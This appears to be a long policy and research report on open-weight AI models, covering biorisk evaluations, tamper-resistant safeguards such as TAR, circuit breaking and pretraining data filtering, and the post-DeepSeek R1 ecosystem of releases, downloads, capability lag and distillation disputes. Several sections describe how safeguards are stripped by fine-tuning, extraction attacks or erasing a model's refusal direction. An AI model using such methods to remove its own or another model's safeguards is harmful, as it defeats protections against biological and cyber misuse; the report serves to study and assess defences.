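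Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) relies even more on comparison with other open models. Reflection, an American start-up, released Beam in November 2026 and rated its biological risk "Limited", meaning it did not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open models. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models, although the top five were within about a point of one another. A score of 31% beats the typical expert. Beam refused 65% of dangerous biology requests, a higher rate than most of the other models.

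Reflection also ran a small trial in which 20 people without a science education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the same virus as in Gopal and colleagues' hackathon. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, the large Chinese model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, and one K3 user scored 56, about 85% of the K3 group's total.

The trial is too weak to support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gave novices material help. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial could not measure how much either model helped beyond what the internet already offers. One person's score of 56 may have been a fluke or a sign of what a more able user could do. The results give only slight evidence that Beam is less helpful than K3 for this purpose.

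### Disputes over the method

Beam also shows a problem with comparing each new release with the latest existing one. Moonshot published K3's weights in July 2026, and four months later they were part of the baseline for Beam. The next developer can compare its model with both. As in the example of the ten developers, every developer may pass while the total risk keeps rising, especially if one releases a more dangerous model without much testing.

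The defence of this practice is that K3 is available whether or not Beam is withheld. This is a good argument for a single developer's decision, but it is inadequate for governments or the field as a whole, which also need to know how far total risk has risen. OpenAI's two questions partly solve this, since the High threshold does not move when a competitor releases something. Comparing each new model with the internet alone, as the laboratory trial did, would also reveal a gradual rise. However, a fixed limit may require a developer to withhold a model that adds no risk.

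Rare catastrophes pose a different problem. A trial would need roughly 7,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase in the worked example, from 0.1% to 0.3%. No laboratory study will come near that size, so researchers test easier steps that more people complete. They then have to guess how success on those steps relates to success in a whole attack.

Multiplying a tiny probability by millions of deaths can also justify restricting almost anything, including textbooks. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want analysts to describe each step that leads to the harm and the defences against it. Information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, and controls on materials might do more good than controls on models. Such defences lower the probability of an attack but don't eliminate it. When the possible harm is this large, it makes sense to plan for the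 upper end of a trial's range instead of its best estimate. For the laboratory trial, that means planning for a success rate 2.35 times as high, instead of the best estimate of 1.32 times.

People also disagree about who should have to produce evidence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that the lack of any catastrophe so far does not show that open models are safe. Hardly anyone may have tried to cause one, and a new model can do things its predecessors couldn't. Because nobody can recall weights once they are released, the paper recommends that developers widen access in stages and release a model fully only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks.

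The same shortage of data makes that standard hard to meet. If a trial of 153 people over eight weeks can't rule out a doubling, few developers will be able to prove that a release is safe, and a strict rule could keep useful models closed indefinitely. A few months of further testing is easiest to justify when a model is well ahead of every other open model, because releasing it then adds more risk for longer.

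## Safeguards meant to survive download

A developer that releases a model can still try to make it harder to misuse. Most developers of chat models train them to refuse dangerous requests, but people who hold the weights can often undo that training cheaply, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards with more tamper resistance, meaning how well a safeguard survives attempts to train it away.

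Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make removal harder. Their 22-person team included Elizabeth Seger and Rishi Bommasani, who had disagreed in earlier papers about how dangerous open models are.

### Rehearsing the attack

In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published a method called TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. The developer acts out an attack during training and adjusts the model so that the attack works less well. In each round, a program copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text as an attacker would, and measures how much the copy has learned. It then changes the original's weights in a direction that should make the same attack teach less. It also trains the original on ordinary text, so that the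 model stays useful. The loss has two parts:

L = L_ordinary(w) + λ · L_attack(w′)

Here w is the original's weights and w′ is the copy's weights after the simulated attack. The first term measures errors on ordinary text, the second is high when the attack has succeeded, and λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance. Tracing the effect of w on w′ exactly would take too much memory, so TAR applies the correction calculated for the copy directly to the original.

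TAR takes a lot of compute because every update needs its own short training run. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left it out of the comparison of defences in *Deep Ignorance* for that reason and because they considered it delicate. They cite two outside tests in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

### Unlearning

Developers use unlearning to try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. They collect one set of text for the model to forget and another for it to retain, then train the model to do badly on the first without getting worse on the second.

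Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, works on the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. It adds small LoRA corrections at several layers. On ordinary text, the corrections leave the numbers nearly unchanged. On hazardous text, they turn each list until it is perpendicular to the original, which means that multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives zero. With lists of two numbers:

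original: (3, 4)
rerouted: (4, −3)
3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0

The later layers learned to use the original pattern, so they can make little of the new one.

The underlying knowledge is probably still in the weights, though. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that describes this kind of change as a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model keeps. In their own tests, circuit breaking quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard without noticing.

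### Tests that were too narrow

Papers proposing defences often report that a model withstood hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods last for only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. Part of the gap may come from counting examples in one case and training steps in the other. A step usually processes a batch of examples, so at 16 per step, 10,000 examples take 625 steps.

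The choice of attack matters more, because a model trained against one kind of tampering may resist that kind and fail against another. Results can also change with the attacker's settings. Most tests cover only fine-tuning, although compressing a model or merging it with another can weaken its safeguards too. The length of the test also affects the result, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences weaken as training continues.

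Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, question the assumption behind TAR and similar defences that an attacker must train the model to make it harmful. A pretrained model already contains a lot of harmful knowledge, so they tried well-known ways of getting it out without fine-tuning. On three standard tests, these simpler methods raised the attack success rate against protected models from less than 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case. The wide range suggests that some defences still help, but a developer who had tested only fine-tuning would have missed the problem.

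Developers of defences have mostly responded by trying to build stronger ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still rehearses attacks during training but scales them up. Casper and colleagues suggest rehearsing a wider variety of attacks, but acknowledge that methods applied after the main training may never remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough.

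### Deep Ignorance

Developers can avoid having to remove hazardous knowledge by never teaching it to a model. O'Brien and colleagues, of EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this by filtering the pretraining text. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used public multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virology. The answers are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves.

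To build the filter, the team had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 scientific documents on these subjects. A simple program kept any training document containing fewer than two of those terms, about 92% of the total. The rest could go to a small classifier derived from BERT and fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimated the probability that each document contained hazardous material and rejected those above a threshold. The filter might therefore keep a school textbook that mentions pathogens, but it would reject a paper on altering viruses. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

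The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the filtered models, the team removed every document that the word search had caught from the main stage of training (8.4% of the total), without using the classifier. A shorter final stage used more specialised text, from which the strong filter again removed everything the search had caught (9.4%), while the weak filter removed only what the classifier also rejected (5.0%).

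It was hard to measure what the models had not learned, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, where guessing would score 25%. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model had to assess each answer separately. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general tests of knowledge, reading and common sense did not noticeably fall.

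O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the hazardous subjects. The models resisted this substantially throughout, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either.

Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Given the relevant summary, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text even when the text comes from the prompt. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied the information.

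O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search engine can find the information, a person could find it without the model. That is only partly reassuring, since a model can read and explain a technical paper much faster than a novice can. But a model that knows no virology may, like an untrained person, be bad at choosing which papers to look for. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

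The team also tried training the models on false information. They had Anthropic's Claude rewrite the hazardous documents, with subtle errors in one version and drastic changes in another, and mixed the results into the training text. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazard questions. The team suspects the false documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

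### What the resistance is worth

The ten thousand steps used 305 million tokens, equal to only about 0.06% of the text the models originally trained on. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing.

O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this objection. They concede that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands, but they expect good training data to be harder to get. The hazard questions and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and collecting truly dangerous material would take more expertise. This is a reasonable defence of filtering when few people have written the knowledge down, but a much weaker one when the missing data is public.

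Filtering also seems to become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They hid individual tokens from the model, or prevented it from learning to predict them, instead of discarding whole documents. A town history can then stay in the training data even if one paragraph describes how a local doctor treated cholera.

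At the largest model size, hiding tokens reduced performance on medical text to about that of an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents reduced it to about that of a model trained with one-thirtieth. The models with hidden tokens scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They were also ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as models treated with a leading unlearning method. They learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, even though a model might be expected to need some medical knowledge to do so.

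### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Filtering faces a harder test with models trained on biological data, because much of that data is public. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California and its partners, predicts DNA much as a language model predicts text, which helps it estimate which mutations cause disease. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, and the developers released the weights, code and training data.

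Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from Evo 2's training data. When they tested the effect, Evo 2 predicted the sequences of such viruses poorly, and its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well the mutated proteins functioned.

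Two groups later tested whether the gap would last if someone supplied the missing data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that fine-tuning partly closed it. Evo 2 then did somewhat better than chance on a prediction task about a virus it had never seen, though much worse than an existing specialised tool. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that the model's improvement carried over quickly to closely related species missing from the new data, but much less well to more distant relatives. They also found useful information about viruses in the numbers inside the model before any fine-tuning.

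GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that leaving out data slows or deters attackers without blocking them. It adds that language models can help people remove such safeguards. If so, a defence that relies on attackers lacking programming skill will weaken as coding assistants improve.

Neither test could show how good Evo 2 would have been without the filter, because there is no unfiltered version to compare it with. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem in October 2026 by training their own models with and without viral proteins. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger models are normally better at predicting how mutations affect proteins. With increasing size, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, compared with 99%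 as much on other proteins.

Restoring what the filter had removed took more computing for larger models. The 3-billion-parameter model needed roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing as a model one-twentieth its size to match an unfiltered model at predicting viral sequences. This still cost less than $80. The cost could become an obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has shown this yet. The team trained each model only once, and its tests measured skill with viral proteins, which differs from the ability to cause harm.

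The models generally needed data from a family of viruses to predict that family's proteins well. Restricting access to new data on the most dangerous viruses might therefore help, although it would not affect sequences that are already public.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text. It has worked less well for general tendencies that don't require any particular knowledge, such as producing abusive language or going along with harmful requests. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate than ordinary ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

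Virology is a good subject to filter out because most users never need it. A model trained without material on altering viruses can still translate a contract or debug a spreadsheet. Vaccine researchers do lose a useful assistant, but they are a fairly small group.

Hacking knowledge is much harder to separate from ordinary programming knowledge. Suppose a program sets aside space for a 64-character name but doesn't check the length of what the user types. A longer name may overwrite whatever is stored next to it, which can crash the program or let an attacker take control. A programmer needs the same understanding to fix this mistake as an attacker needs to exploit it. Filtering every discussion of such mistakes from the training data would probably produce a model that writes less secure code. The model might still work out the danger from ordinary programming manuals, and removing those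 too would make it useless to programmers.

Software also gives quicker feedback than biology, where an experiment may take weeks and need a laboratory. A model that can run programs can try an attack on a test machine, read the error message and try again, so it depends less on having memorised the method. Casper and colleagues still list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also harming defensive security work.

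Filtering biology data doesn't guarantee success either. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suspect the details of the method matter, but developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to compare methods.

### Filters that run beside the model

Another option is to leave the main model unchanged and have a second, smaller model screen requests and answers, as hosts of closed models often do. The host writes rules in ordinary language, such as a ban on instructions for making weapons, and its software sends a refusal whenever the smaller model finds a violation.

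The French company Mistral released an open-weight filter of this kind, Shieldstral, in 2026. It checks text and images, and Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A small filter is cheaper to run on every message. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have also released filters to go with their open models.

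Separate filters are most useful to someone who runs an open model for other people. A school can block material that a hospital would allow, and either can change its rules without retraining the main model. But people who run the model for themselves can leave the filter out, as they can with Stable Diffusion's. Separate filters therefore make honest services safer but do almost nothing about the misuse that tamper resistance is meant to prevent.

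### Weights for verified users

A developer could also limit who receives the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, propose stricter conditions for more capable models, with some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes. They compare this with restricted medical databases. But a single recipient can defeat the restriction by leaking the weights, as the LLaMA leak showed.

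Split deployment would give the developer more control. Users download most of the model, but a few layers stay on the developer's server. Nobody can run the model without contacting that server, so the developer can watch for misuse or cut someone off. But the constant exchange of data slows the model down, and outsiders can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Casper and colleagues say researchers don't yet know how much harder reconstruction becomes when the missing part is larger.

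Hardware locking makes a model run only on approved chips, which many users would not have. Another method keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs, but current versions can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far too small for a good chatbot. None of these arrangements gives users the independence of a normal open-weight release, but Casper and colleagues treat them as possible steps toward one.

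A newer approach confines hazardous knowledge to a small group of weights during training. The developer can then delete those weights from the public version and give the complete model to vetted virologists, who would have little use for a filtered one. Maiwald and colleagues cite a July 2026 study of this method in language models with up to five billion parameters. The complete model would still need protection from leaks.

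### What developers do in practice

Few developers report using any of these defences. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of open language models released between January and mid-October 2025, each from a different organisation.

| Safeguard | Families whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Removing or selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
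| Tamper-resistant training | 0 of 10 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Technical methods of staged release | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace copies and variants | 0 of 10 |

The figure for training data is less impressive than it looks, because Alibaba and Google gave the subject one to three sentences each and some of the other descriptions were about later safety training, not pretraining text. But developers may have used safeguards without writing about them. Of the developers whose image and video generators are commonly used for deepfakes, only those behind FLUX and Alibaba's Wan mentioned selecting data for safety.

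Developers have little commercial reason to do more. They pay for the extra work and risk making the model less useful to customers, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Choosing a defence is also hard, because researchers haven't agreed on which attacks a fair test should include or whether to measure resistance in steps, money or effort.

Researchers also don't yet know how well filters work across many languages, or how often a model can piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless documents. A developer may discover only after a long and expensive training run that a filter has failed.

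Testing the original models would also miss the versions other people make from them. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that a quick search of Hugging Face turns up about 7,000 models users have altered specifically to remove their safeguards. Hosting sites cannot practically run thorough tests on that many models, and new ones arrive every day.

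## Who releases, uses and benefits from open models since DeepSeek R1

The supply of strong models that people can download and alter grew quickly after 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. DeepSeek released all 671 billion parameters under the MIT licence, so anyone could sell products built on R1 or train other models on its answers. It also released six smaller models, made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on text R1 generated.

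### How R1 learned to reason

OpenAI had released a model of this kind, o1-preview, four months earlier, but hid its raw reasoning and published little about its training. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), described a training method. The company started from V3, a model it had already pretrained, and trained it on maths problems, programming exercises and other questions whose answers a program can check, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

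For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Training then made each answer more or less likely, depending on how its reward r compared with the rewards of the others:

A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose four answers are correct and score 1, while the other twelve score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a starting model that already gets some answers right.

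Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, the model generated about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths contest for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer and included more checking and more changes of approach.

The output of this first model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek began by training on a few thousand readable examples, and it added a reward for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly reduced performance. It later fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1. DeepSeek's own paper gives many of the training settings, but the company kept the examples and V3's pretraining text private.

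DeepSeek estimated that the computing for V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, and later reported another $294,000 for R1. These sums exclude salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. The V3 figure still alarmed investors who had expected good models to need ever more hardware, and Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion on 27 January 2025.

Other Chinese companies moved toward open releases, including Baidu and MiniMax, which had both previously preferred closed models. According to Hugging Face, Baidu published nothing on its platform in 2024 and more than 100 repositories in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent increased their releases eight- or ninefold.

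R1 mattered less as a product. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely too strong, but the paper fairly contrasts R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which were released in 2026 and can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its money.

### Chinese releases and the American response

Alibaba publishes Qwen models in many sizes, while Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM) concentrate on very large ones. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission on China, Luong (2026) describes a feedback loop in which free weights and low prices attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. But a downloaded model sends nothing back to its developer, so the improvements must come from published derivatives, outside research and customers of the developer's own API.

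*过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, summarises Hugging Face's summer report. In the first seven months of 2026, the largest new Chinese open model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of those months, no original American model had more than 130 billion. The article lists two exceptions, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion parameters, and Inkling, with 952 billion, from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff. The count seems to omit Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model that the American start-up Arcee began releasing in January, according to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026).

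Most American releases above 100 billion parameters in that period were Chinese models fine-tuned, compressed or converted for particular hardware. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 repositories in 2026, far more than anyone else. They adapted many of the models to their own chips, because free models help them sell processors.

OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss in August 2025. In autumn 2026, Thinking Machines, Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection released models that drew attention. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a very large model, on 1 December.

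Chinese models have generally had more permissive licences than American ones. Of 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters released in 2026, 81% carried an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American models of that size. But the terms for the best Chinese models are getting stricter. Moonshot added its revenue limit with K3, and Z.ai moved from the MIT licence for GLM-5.2 to its own licence for GLM-5.3, published in September, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. Perhaps these companies have more to lose from permissive licences now that their models are good enough to sell.

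### What the download counts measure

Hugging Face now hosts more than three million public models, but by July 2026, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. The summer report found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, whereas the spring report put the share at about half. Even if none of the models added between January and July had reached 200 downloads, the share would have risen only to about 60%, so the two reports must use different counting methods.

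Among models of known size, those with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare their meanings. It was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, or about seven million times a day.

The model's seven million daily downloads clearly don't represent seven million choices by people, because Hugging Face generally counts a download when a program requests a particular file from a repository. An automated test that fetches the model every time it runs can add thousands. Download counts understate the use of large models, because a hosting company can download K3 once and serve it to thousands of customers who don't appear in the count. Copies from other sites aren't counted either. The 83% figure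 therefore shows which files programs request most often, but is a poor measure of how much work small models do.

Counts by country have further problems. Chinese models took 41% of downloads in the year to February 2026 and American ones 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, which draws on Hugging Face's spring report. The spring report also attributes 39% of downloads in 2025 to independent or unaffiliated developers. The three shares add up to 116.5%, so they can't be parts of the same total. One count probably assigns many of the independent developers to a country and the other doesn't.

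A study reported in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* used Hugging Face data on popular new models and put China at 44.2% and the United States at 27.9%. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in summer 2025. China's lead is therefore well established, but its size depends on what the analyst includes.

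The published figures for Qwen's derivatives disagree for similar reasons.

| Derivatives | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | Qwen's derivatives on Hugging Face, March 2026 | Luong |
| Over 113,000 | Derivatives of the Qwen family, March 2026 | Hugging Face |
| Over 200,000 | All models tagged "Qwen", March 2026 | Hugging Face |
| 151,448 | Qwen-based models, summer 2026 | Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face |

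Hugging Face's fall report put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 170,000, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That fits the summer figure, since users were adding 180 to 210 derivatives a day, or roughly 24,000 over four months. The figure of 200,000 doesn't fit the other two because it relies on tags, which anyone can add.

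Download totals for Qwen vary too. The summer report gives 2.045 billion for the whole family. It separately counts about 39.6 million downloads a month for Qwen files in GGUF, a format for running compressed models at home. Volunteers make many of those files. The study in The Decoder found only 2.7 billion downloads for all Chinese developers combined, but it covered an earlier period and a narrower set of models.

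Traffic is a better measure of work done. According to Mozilla, the marketplace OpenRouter handled more text requests for DeepSeek's models than for any other developer's in August 2026, the first month an open model had led. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text there had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. However, OpenRouter attracts people who want to switch between models, and its figures don't include companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

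### How far behind open models are

The capability lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts it at about four months on average. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months, and Hugging Face's fall report gives two to five months.

Each group uses different data. Epoch combines many tests into a single score, and Hugging Face took its range from a combined leaderboard by AI World. Mozilla worked from data collected by METR, a non-profit that finds how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails half the time. By Mozilla's estimate, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can handle tasks

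2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. Mozilla has open models doubling every 3.9 months, which would let them catch up in about 11 months if both trends held. That is a weak basis for a forecast, because open developers advance partly by copying methods that closed laboratories have already shown to work.

The date of measurement also matters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day each open model's weights came out to the first public closed model that scored at least as high.

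| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. A lag measured on release day is therefore shorter than the average lag between releases. All these estimates exclude models that closed laboratories have built but not released.

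Cloutier and colleagues warn against judging every generation of models by the same tests, since each test suits the models of its time. An old test can make the gap look small because all the models now score near the top. The gap also varies greatly by task. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, GLM-5.3 and K3 each solved 69% of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70% and the leading model 74%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 13%, and most of the open models less than 10%. A laboratory choosing a research assistant would therefore learn very little from an average gap of four months. Hacking ability also needs to be measured separately.

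Open models are usually cheaper, though the difference is smaller per task than per token. GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5 costs $50, about 11 times as much. But a model that writes more text or needs more attempts uses more tokens per task. On DeepSWE, the average task cost $3.99 with GLM-5.3 and $13.41 with Fable 5, about 3.4 times as much. Mozilla found that the best open model in September trailed the closed leader by three points on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. Prices can also rise, as they did in August, when DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level.

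### The dispute over distillation

Open developers may be staying close to the leaders partly by distilling closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to build competitors. Soon after R1 appeared, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba, which denied it. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes. Anthropic's account records can show who probably sent the questions, but only the accused companies know whether they trained on the answers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells the product it says others copied.

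Judging by the number of exchanges, the accusation against DeepSeek seems weaker than those against MiniMax and Moonshot. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the February exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. R1's main round of fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples, so several million good answers would be a very useful training set. A company could have 150,000 exchanges with a rival's model just by testing it thoroughly, although Anthropic says the questions were designed to extract training material.

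Distillation can't account for all of R1's ability. R1-Zero improved by trying problems and having a program check its answers, which requires no teacher model. DeepSeek has said that it did not train R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI, but that V3's pretraining text came from the web and probably included some chatbot answers. DeepSeek openly distilled the six small models released with R1 from its own model.

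Closed developers also object to distillation on safety grounds, since a student model can acquire a teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Their critics reply that these companies trained on other people's books and websites without asking. As closed developers get better at blocking distillation, it should become clearer how much it matters to the capability lag. If open models have depended on it heavily, the lag will grow.

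### Who gains access

Supporters of openness say it gives good tools to people whom commercial developers would ignore, and Mozilla opens its 2026 report with three cases. One concerns te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of labelled speech from volunteers and built speech recognition with free software. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them instead of making them freely available online, partly because people feared that a foreign company would sell their language back to them. The case is good evidence for sharing libraries and methods, but hardly for sharing everything.

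East African farmers can use the phone app PlantVillage Nuru to diagnose cassava disease by pointing the camera at a leaf, without an internet connection. In field research published in 2020, the app identified disease symptoms correctly 65% of the time, compared with 40% to 58% for agricultural advisers and 18% to 31% for farmers. Its neural network is small enough to run on a cheap phone, so farmers would keep this benefit even under strict limits on the release of very large models.

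Mozilla's third case is the fully open Swiss model, Apertus, which two universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, and its training text covers more than 1,000 languages, though many of them make up only a tiny share of it. Apertus is well behind the leading models, but a hospital or ministry can inspect the training data and run the model on its own machines. South Korea has a similar aim and chose five domestic companies in 2025 to build national models.

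Researchers have benefited greatly from open models. At the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one, according to Hugging Face's fall report. Some safety research is impossible without access to a model's weights. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues examined the numbers inside 13 open chat models and found that refusals depended largely on a single pattern in those numbers, called a direction. Erasing it made the models stop refusing. The finding explained why safety training is so fragile and became the basis of the free tutorials for removing refusals.

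All these users needed skill, and the largest models also need expensive machines. On the index Mozilla used, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

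| Difficulty with open models | Share of 1,411 developers |
|---|---|
| Cost of infrastructure or computing | 27% |
| Security, privacy or legal compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Performance not good enough | 17% |

Only 12% reported no major challenges. The survey's regional breakdown has no column for Africa, and its respondents already develop software, so the survey probably understates the obstacles for everyone else.

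A small organisation can avoid most of these problems by paying a company to host an open model. This is cheap and often sensible, but the organisation loses the privacy and offline use that made the weights attractive. Language remains an obstacle either way. According to Hugging Face, models are used most in the regions that produce them. Few developers have a commercial reason to collect good text in a language whose speakers are few or poor.

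### Does openness spread power?

If only a few companies could run advanced AI, they could set prices, decide what the models will discuss and cut off customers or whole countries. Open weights weaken that control. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that open weights help distribute "AI leadership" across companies, institutions and communities (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Nvidia profits when more organisations run their own models, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives.

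There is some evidence that users benefit from open weights. When DeepSeek raised its prices, customers could look for another host running the same weights, which is impossible with a closed model. Users can also change what they dislike about a model. R1 repeats the Chinese government's position on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and within a month of its release Perplexity, an American search company, published a version fine-tuned to answer questions on those subjects directly.

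The objection is that people who can use a model can't necessarily make the next one. A few companies train nearly all the large open models, and they can stop publishing or tighten their licences, as Meta did with Muse Spark and Moonshot with K3. People keep the models they have already downloaded, but those are likely to be well behind newer models within a year.

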